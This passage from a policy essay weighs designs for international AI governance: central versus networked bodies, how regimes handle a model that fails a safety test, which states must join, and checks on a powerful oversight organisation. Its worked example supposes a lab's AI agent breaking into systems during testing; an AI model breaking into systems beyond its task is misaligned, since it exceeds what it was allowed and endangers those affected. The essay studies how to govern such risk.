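*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws lessons from earlier international regimes. It treats centralisation as a matter of degree, with trade highly centralised and environmental protection much less so.

Their strongest argument for a central body is its authority. The World Trade Organization (WTO) became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Without a central authority, treaties can undermine each other. The Montreal Protocol long encouraged companies to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with HFCs, which are potent greenhouse gases, while climate negotiators were trying to cut such gases. A single body is also easier to take part in, because a small country with two AI specialists cannot send them to ten organisations' meetings.

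However, governments take a long time to create central bodies. Cihon and colleagues cite trade talks in 1947, in which 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38% cut. It is less clear whether a central body is easier to capture. Lobbyists can save effort by targeting one institution, and Cihon and colleagues point to undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. But powerful states and companies can also afford to send people to every meeting of several separate bodies.

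A central body can also be a single point of failure. The United States blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals court, which in December 2019 left it unable to hear new cases from any member. Cihon and colleagues argue that a scattered system fails as badly only if all its parts fail at once. This is true only when several bodies do the same job. If the world's only AI inspectorate failed, a separate standards body could not replace it.

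Even where several bodies do the same job, much depends on whose approval a developer needs. Suppose that any competent regulator has a 10% chance of approving a dangerous model by mistake and a 10% chance of rejecting a safe one. If regulators make their mistakes independently, the results are:

| Who has to approve a model | Chance that a dangerous model is released | Chance that a safe model is released |
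|---|---|---|
| One global regulator | 10% | 90% |
| Any one of ten regulators | 65% | Almost 100% |
| All ten regulators | Almost 0% | 35% |

Ten regulators would therefore be worse than one at stopping dangerous models if a developer needed only one approval to release its model everywhere. They would be much better if each could block a release, but they would also block most safe models. Real regulators would probably share tests and make some of the same mistakes, so the three rules would differ less than they do in the table.

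A developer that looked for the most lenient regulator would be forum shopping. Governments do this too. Rich countries moved negotiations over intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the WTO, despite protests from poorer countries. Forum shopping can also rescue a stalled negotiation. Campaigners against landmines left a slow UN process and won a ban in a new forum, although the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

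The Carnegie Endowment favours a network partly because membership can vary with the task. Every country could take part in sharing benefits, while a smaller group with the relevant skills worked on more technical tasks. The network could also start with voluntary agreements instead of waiting for a treaty. The Carnegie Endowment acknowledges that the network may leave gaps, duplicate work and make it hard to hold governments to account. The network may also encourage rivals such as the United States and China to set up competing bodies.

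By late 2026 the world had something close to this network. The UN panel assesses the science, ISO and the group of AI safety institutes work on testing, and the United States and China have announced a channel for AI incidents. None of these bodies can enforce a ban. Cihon and colleagues observe that separate institutions sometimes merge without central direction, as trade agreements did in forming the WTO, but that process took nearly half a century.

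*Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), a UN University paper, concludes that governments can't simply copy an existing institution to deal with frontier AI. A mixed arrangement therefore seems most promising. One authority needs to set the thresholds for a ban and keep the chip register, because a developer could exploit any conflict between two thresholds or two registers. Several bodies can carry out scientific assessment and safety research, and having more than one may help, since one group can check another's findings.

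Cihon and colleagues warn that a badly designed central body could be worse than none, because it might block better efforts. They suggest letting the body expand in stages, renegotiating its terms periodically or giving its rules an expiry date. Expiry dates suit technical standards, but if a ban lapsed automatically, any major power could end it by refusing to renew it.

### When the joint lab's own model fails a test

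Suppose the lab builds a new AI agent and the safety agency tests it for break-ins, using the earlier example's limit of one per 10,000 runs. The agent breaks in 12 times in 30,000 runs, which is four times the limit. This is very unlikely to be due to chance, because an agent exactly at the limit would average three break-ins in 30,000 runs and would reach 12 in fewer than one in 10,000 such tests.

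The lab has 30 member states and expects the agent to earn $12 billion a year. Repairs would take six months and cost the members $6 billion in lost income. Releasing the agent now would cause an expected $15 billion of harm, but two-thirds of it would fall on countries outside the organisation. The members would therefore suffer $5 billion of harm to gain $6 billion, and the world would lose a net $9 billion. The members would have a financial reason to vote for release even if they all accepted the test result.

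Under the Initiative's design, the safety agency could refuse to approve the agent, but the members might not need to overrule it. According to the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Submittal to Future of Life Institute's "Call for proposed designs"*, the organisation would define "safe AGI" and regularly update the definition, including how much catastrophic risk was acceptable. If the members raised the limit to five break-ins per 10,000 runs, the agent would pass without repairs. The Initiative promises effective checks and balances, but its outline includes no court, route of appeal or way to settle disputes between agencies.

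The IT Security Agency might provide a second barrier if its equipment controlled who could copy the agent's weights. But all three agencies would answer to the same member states. Ho and colleagues' plan could make the lab and the standards body separate organisations, but separating them would help little if the same governments controlled both.

Some proposals add a judicial function. *A Narrow Path* includes a tribunal, and the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* includes a means of settling disputes. *International AI Institutions* describes Gutierrez's proposal for an international body that would issue "red notices" about dangerous AI. Developers and member states could contest a notice before an arbitration board.

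The table compares how the main designs might handle the failed test. Where a proposal does not specify a step, the entry gives the most likely reading.

| Design | Who can stop the release | Who hears an appeal | What happens if the bodies disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harnessing AI Risk Initiative | The safety agency | No one specified | The member states probably decide |
| Ho and colleagues | National regulators, using the international standard | National courts | Each country decides for itself |
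| *A Narrow Path* | The safety commission | The tribunal | The tribunal decides |
| *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* | The standards agency, through national licences | The dispute-settlement body | That body decides, unless the council treats the matter as political |
| Carnegie Endowment | Any country, for its own market | That country's courts | Countries go their own ways |

A network of national regulators would offer some protection, because each country could keep the agent out of its own market. But the network would not stop a host country from letting the lab release the weights, which people elsewhere could then download.

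A court would not be enough if members could change the limit before the court ruled. The treaty should therefore fix the limit before a test and apply any later increase only to new models. An increase could also require a published opinion from the scientific panel and approval by a large majority of members. In an emergency, such as an epidemic that the agent could help fight, the safety agency might allow limited use on the lab's own computers instead of a general release.

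The lab would also need a fair appeal, because the safety agency could make mistakes. For example, the evaluators might have mislabelled the system the agent entered, which was part of its assigned task. The court could ask outside evaluators to repeat the test, but it should not decide how much danger is acceptable. If the lab blamed faulty recording equipment, the IT Security Agency could examine the equipment. If there was a fault, the test would be void, but the agent would still have to pass another one.

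Countries outside the organisation should also be able to appeal, since they would suffer most of the harm in this example. Judges could serve single terms so they would not need members' votes for reappointment. Sitting judges could stay in office until their successors took over, to avoid the WTO's problem.

The agent should not be released until the appeal is over. Each month of waiting would cost the members $1 billion, so the court would need a deadline, but missing the deadline should not release the agent automatically. The host government might still seize the weights. Forethought's idea of dividing encrypted weights among several countries would work better here than for a model in daily use, because the lab would need to unlock the agent only for another test.

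## Which states would have to join, and on what terms

A country outside the organisation could appeal against its decisions or, if it had a frontier developer, ignore them. The number of states that have to join depends on the function. Ten countries can write a test for AI agents or pay for a research laboratory. A worldwide ban needs the United States and China, which have the leading developers, and the places that supply the chip industry, mainly Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. It also needs any country with enough money and electricity to host a very large data centre, such as the Gulf states.

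Taiwan's membership would be awkward because it does not belong to the UN and Beijing objects when it joins treaties as a state. But Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", and the IAEA inspects its nuclear plants under an agreement that includes the United States. A similar arrangement could let AI inspectors into Taiwan's chip factories.

Governments could start with an agreement between the United States and China, with a coalition of other countries, or with a UN process open to everyone.

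### The United States and China first

The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1967, and other countries negotiated changes before signing began the next July. In return for giving up nuclear weapons, these countries won promises of access to nuclear power and of talks on disarmament. Many still complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their promise on disarmament. France and China joined only in 1992, and India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined.

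An AI agreement between the United States and China could cover most frontier development as soon as it took effect. The Elders, a group of former heads of state and government, wrote in September 2026 that they want the two countries to begin negotiating common safety standards.

The two governments have agreed on much less. That month they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release as part of the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

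Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had called for cooperation to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The official Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI, and the US government had not published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared.

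The next day Trump announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that there were no details of what the guardrails would be, when negotiators would write them or how they would apply. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had not gone into definitions, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

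The military pledge is the most specific result, but it does not limit the training, testing or release of any model. It would also be hard to verify, because a foreign inspector could not tell whether an officer had made a decision or just approved a computer's choice.

The two countries are still competing. Three days before the summit, the American government tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent abroad. Trump said afterwards that "whoever wins SI wins", meaning super intelligence. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan said the United States appeared to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. China has little reason to accept that arrangement permanently.

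The United States could relax its limits on chip exports to China if China let inspectors monitor the chips. Unmonitored chips would shorten China's breakout time. But Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they can already buy under licence because China is trying to build its own. If so, China would concede less in return for chips each year.

Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), so a quarrel over tariffs could easily disrupt talks on AI.

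### A coalition of other countries

The main official alternative is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the declaration on human control of AI that Finland and Norway launched at the UN on 21 September. It asks for mandatory testing, common standards, independent evaluation of models and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

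This institution would perform the Initiative's first function, setting standards, and might need some governance-support systems for verification. It would have no laboratory and no stated power to stop a project. If a model crossed a threshold, governments would meet, but the Call does not specify what they would do next. The Call also leaves the thresholds to later negotiations, as Hindustan Times noted.

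The 22 people who signed at the launch represented 20 countries and the European Commission, as Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil did not sign at the launch. By late November, 32 states and the Commission had joined, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

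The two sponsors are flexible about where the institution would belong. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, prefers a UN body like the IAEA but does not want people to reject the idea just because of the UN's name. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, hopes the G7 and the G20 will take it up because they are more focused. Both spoke to Politico, and DCNews reported their comments in *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

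France sponsored a separate declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which President Emmanuel Macron presented at an online meeting on 9 November. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed at once, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). The United States was not among these first signatories, although Bessent took part in the meeting. Two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

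Unlike the Finnish and Norwegian text, the Paris Call has the signatures of leading American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and the other companies that signed promised to publish known risks, admit qualified outside evaluators and build in ways to interrupt their models. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders (ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026)). The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties (Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026)). The French group CeSIA complained that the text lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

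Without the United States and China, a coalition could still write standards for AI sold to its members, ban dangerous training on its own territory, fund safety research and develop monitoring equipment, but it could not send inspectors to data centres in either country.

### What access to markets could buy

A coalition could try to influence foreign developers by setting conditions for selling in its members' markets. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) proposes that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the EU admit to their markets only companies that accept pre-release testing and independent audits. Macron wants market access to depend on accepting the Paris Call's principles. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants the terms of sale to require that buyers be able to cut off a model in an emergency.

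The countries that LaForge and Orr name produce roughly 29% of the world's GDP, slightly more than the United States, so they are an important market. They could still account for a much larger or smaller share of any one developer's sales.

Suppose a developer has sales of $50 billion a year, a quarter of them in the coalition, and keeps half of each dollar after the cost of serving customers. Leaving the coalition's markets would cost it

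$50 billion × 0.25 × 0.5 = $6.25 billion a year.

It would spend $300 million a year on tests and audits to avoid that loss, and would probably also accept a delay that cost $3 billion. But if the coalition demanded that it stop training stronger models, and it expected the next one to earn $30 billion in profit, it could give up those customers for almost five years and still come out ahead. The coalition could therefore use market access to secure testing, but probably not to halt frontier development.

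Even the testing might cover too little, because a company could submit the model it sells and keep a stronger, untested one for its own research. The coalition could refuse all products from any company that broke the rules anywhere, but it would need evidence from inside foreign laboratories. Its members would also have to stay united while their own businesses went without good AI, and Washington might retaliate with tariffs.

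Some of these countries have more power as suppliers than as customers. If the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan stopped supplying chip-makers with machines, memory and materials, the production of AI chips would suffer badly, though developers could keep using the chips they had. The three governments would probably take such a drastic step only if they thought a disaster was close, because the Dutch machines contain American parts and all three countries rely on the United States for their defence.

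### The Initiative's constituent assembly

At many treaty conferences, one unwilling government can weaken the text or delay everyone else. In *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention*, Guerreschi and Savio want to avoid this by copying how the American states replaced their first constitution.

Under that constitution, Congress could not levy taxes, and any amendment needed the consent of all 13 states. Delegates from five states met at Annapolis in 1786 and called for a larger convention. Twelve states sent delegates to Philadelphia the next year. The delegates wrote a new constitution that would take effect once nine states had ratified it and would bind only the states that did.

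In the version for AI, as few as seven diverse states would design an assembly and recruit dozens more. The assembly would write a charter that took effect once 65% of the participating states had ratified it, a slightly lower share than nine out of 13. The United States and China could join at any time, on equal terms or with somewhat more voting power than the formula gave them. Guerreschi and Savio mention rules for electing the assembly, and the Initiative wants citizens to take part directly, but it is unclear who would vote for the elected delegates. Governments without free elections at home would be unlikely to hold them for the assembly.

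The assembly would initially weight votes by population and GDP, according to the Initiative's *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI*. The table shows one possible result, using rough 2025 figures and weighting the two factors equally.

| | Share of world population | Share of world GDP | Share of votes if every country joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 17% | 17% | 17% |
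| United States | 4% | 26% | 15% |
| European Union | 6% | 18% | 12% |
| India | 18% | 4% | 11% |
| Nigeria | 3% | 0.3% | 2% |
| Barbados | 0.003% | 0.006% | 0.005% |

The United States could easily lose a vote in this assembly, and Barbados would have only about one vote in 20,000. The US Constitutional Convention of 1787 responded to a similar complaint from small states by creating two chambers, one with seats based on population and one with two seats for every state. A global assembly could do the same, but a majority in the second chamber might represent only a small share of the world's population.

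The first seven states to join would receive temporary advantages and write the initial rules. These rewards give cautious governments a reason to join early, when they would otherwise let others take the risk and join later if the project succeeded. But each privilege for the founders makes membership less attractive to latecomers, the most important of which would be the United States and China.

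The American precedent suggests that a few states can start without waiting for unanimity, but it is otherwise a poor guide. The strongest states took part from the beginning. Virginia, the largest, called the Annapolis meeting, and Pennsylvania hosted the convention. Even after the ninth state ratified in June 1788, the union could hardly have worked without Virginia and New York, which ratified in the following weeks by 89 votes to 79 and 30 to 27. An AI charter without the United States and China would have the same problem.

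The 13 states also had much more in common than the members of an AI assembly would. They had just fought a war together, shared a Congress and mostly spoke the same language. They could put heavy pressure on a state that stayed out, whereas seven small countries could not do the same to the United States. Rhode Island joined in May 1790, days after the Senate voted to cut off trade with it.

The US constitution was approved by specially elected conventions, not by state legislatures as Guerreschi and Savio write, partly because the legislatures were about to lose power. A global charter, by contrast, would normally need the approval of the national governments whose power it would reduce. Treaties bind only the countries that accept them, so a country that refused would have no obligations to the organisation. If 30 countries took part, 20 ratifications would bring the charter into force,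 even if the ten that refused owned nearly all the chips.

The attempt to recruit the first seven states failed, and Guerreschi's group now mainly tries to win over people who might persuade Trump to take the lead on a treaty with Xi. That change makes sense for enforcement, but the assembly would lose much of its purpose if other countries had to accept a text that the two presidents had already settled.

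### A process open to every country

UN Secretary-General António Guterres argues that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body that represents the whole world. He noted that 111 of the countries at its July meeting on AI governance had never taken part in any discussion of AI. The number of leaders who raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly rose from three in 2017 to 135 in 2026, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

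At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to begin talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that cannot do this work themselves (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). He wants it ready within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

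Countries would use the framework to build their own safety systems. It would not be a treaty or a regulation, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said before the summit. Guterres wants shared terms and comparable assessments, though he does not expect one model to suit every country, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). A regulator in Kenya could then use a test carried out in Singapore.

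Poorer countries have practical reasons to take part. Gill cited a count of 500 computer incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. Participants in Barbados proposed regional pools of AI chips, and Guterres has proposed a fund for training and equipment. The pools and the fund would share some of AI's benefits without a joint laboratory, though they would not be enough to build a frontier model.

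Several meetings in 2027 could take these plans further. The UN's second dialogue on AI governance is due in New York, Geneva will host an AI summit in June, and Britain intends to make AI a prominent part of its G20 presidency. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) write in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that keeping up the momentum is a key task for his successor.

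The UN could also try to ban dangerous AI without the countries that build it, as it did with nuclear weapons. In July 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty prohibiting them, and it took effect in January 2021. Supporters believe the treaty makes the weapons less acceptable, but none of the nine nuclear-armed countries has joined. The General Assembly cannot impose a ban on countries that reject it, and the United States or China could veto one in the Security Council.

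The table compares what each route could achieve if the missing states stayed out.

| Function | United States and China, without the rest | Coalition, without those two | UN process, without those two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Rules for most frontier developers | Rules for AI sold to members | Voluntary guidance for most countries |
| Enforcing bans | Strong over their own companies, weak over each other | Members' territory only | Members' territory only |
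| Developing safe AI | Ample money and chips, but great reluctance to share secrets | Safety research, and perhaps a costly frontier lab | Shared computing for poorer countries |
| Governance-support systems | Equipment that both have tested | Useful designs that the two may not trust | A shared network, probably after long negotiations |

These routes can overlap. A coalition could develop tests and sensors while the United States and China were still negotiating, and the two countries could adopt them later if their own engineers were allowed to examine them. A US–China agreement would also need a wider process to bring in chip-making countries and countries that might host hidden data centres. Governments that start on all three routes may write incompatible rules or use one set of talks as an excuse to delay another.

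### Who would restrain the organisation

If every important state joined, the organisation could find and stop large AI projects almost anywhere. Some people fear that power more than they fear AI. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that a world monarchy would end in despotism, and he preferred a federation of free states. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan guessed the chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least as long was 0.1% if the number of countries did not fall, and 25% if it fell to one. The difference makes sense because dictatorships today have foreign rivals, and their subjects can compare themselves with people elsewhere and sometimes escape.

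An AI safety organisation could become oppressive even though it would not need the army or general powers over people's lives that a world government would have. A director who owed favours to one country could ignore that country's hidden chips and repeatedly send inspectors to its rivals. Officials could use the chip register to punish a disobedient government or find out which newspapers and opposition parties were renting computers.

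The danger would be much greater if the organisation also ran the only lawful frontier laboratory, because it would then have superior AI as well as the power to halt projects. This is another argument for keeping the laboratory separate.

Power would also be concentrated without a global body. Guterres warns that it is already moving from states to a small number of companies and people, and The Elders point out that most of those companies are in two countries. Critics of a global body have to compare its dangers with that trend.

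Guerreschi and Savio propose several safeguards: regular reviews of the charter, large majorities for constitutional changes, citizens' assemblies, better media systems and digital tools that make decisions easier to follow. They claim many such measures have been proven to reduce the risk substantially. National experience may support some of these measures, but no one has tried them on an organisation with this much power over every country. Guerreschi and Savio concede that concentrated wealth and new media have distorted American democracy, despite its constitution.

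Each safeguard also has a drawback. Requiring two-thirds of the vote for new powers stops a bare majority from extending the organisation's reach, but if removing a power also takes two-thirds, just over a third of the vote can keep an abused power in place. The treaty could make powers easier to suspend than to create, but then a minority that wanted to build dangerous AI could suspend the ban. A right to withdraw has a similar problem, because both states harmed by the organisation and states violating its rules could use it to escape.

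Choosing the members of a citizens' assembly by lot makes them harder to bribe in advance. But they would depend on experts to explain the evidence, some of which would be secret. Such assemblies are better suited to reviewing the organisation's general conduct than to deciding whether someone is hiding a training run in a particular data centre.

The treaty could protect privacy more directly with a narrow mandate that limits inspectors to large chip clusters and forbids them to read personal data. This would work well until better training methods made smaller clusters dangerous and the organisation asked to inspect them too. Governments might eventually have to choose between monitoring ordinary computers and letting the ban weaken. They could require a new treaty before inspections are extended to homes and small offices, so that officials could not make that choice alone.

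Emergencies would strain all these protections. If a government seized a large data centre, courts and assemblies would probably respond too slowly. Inspectors could be allowed to order an immediate halt that expired after 30 days unless a wider vote confirmed it. The limit would prevent a mistaken order from lasting for years, provided the director could not reissue it.

Leaving police and soldiers under national control is probably the most dependable protection against abuse by a captured organisation. It could still issue an abusive order, but it would need governments to carry it out, and they could refuse. However, the United States or China could refuse a justified order just as easily.
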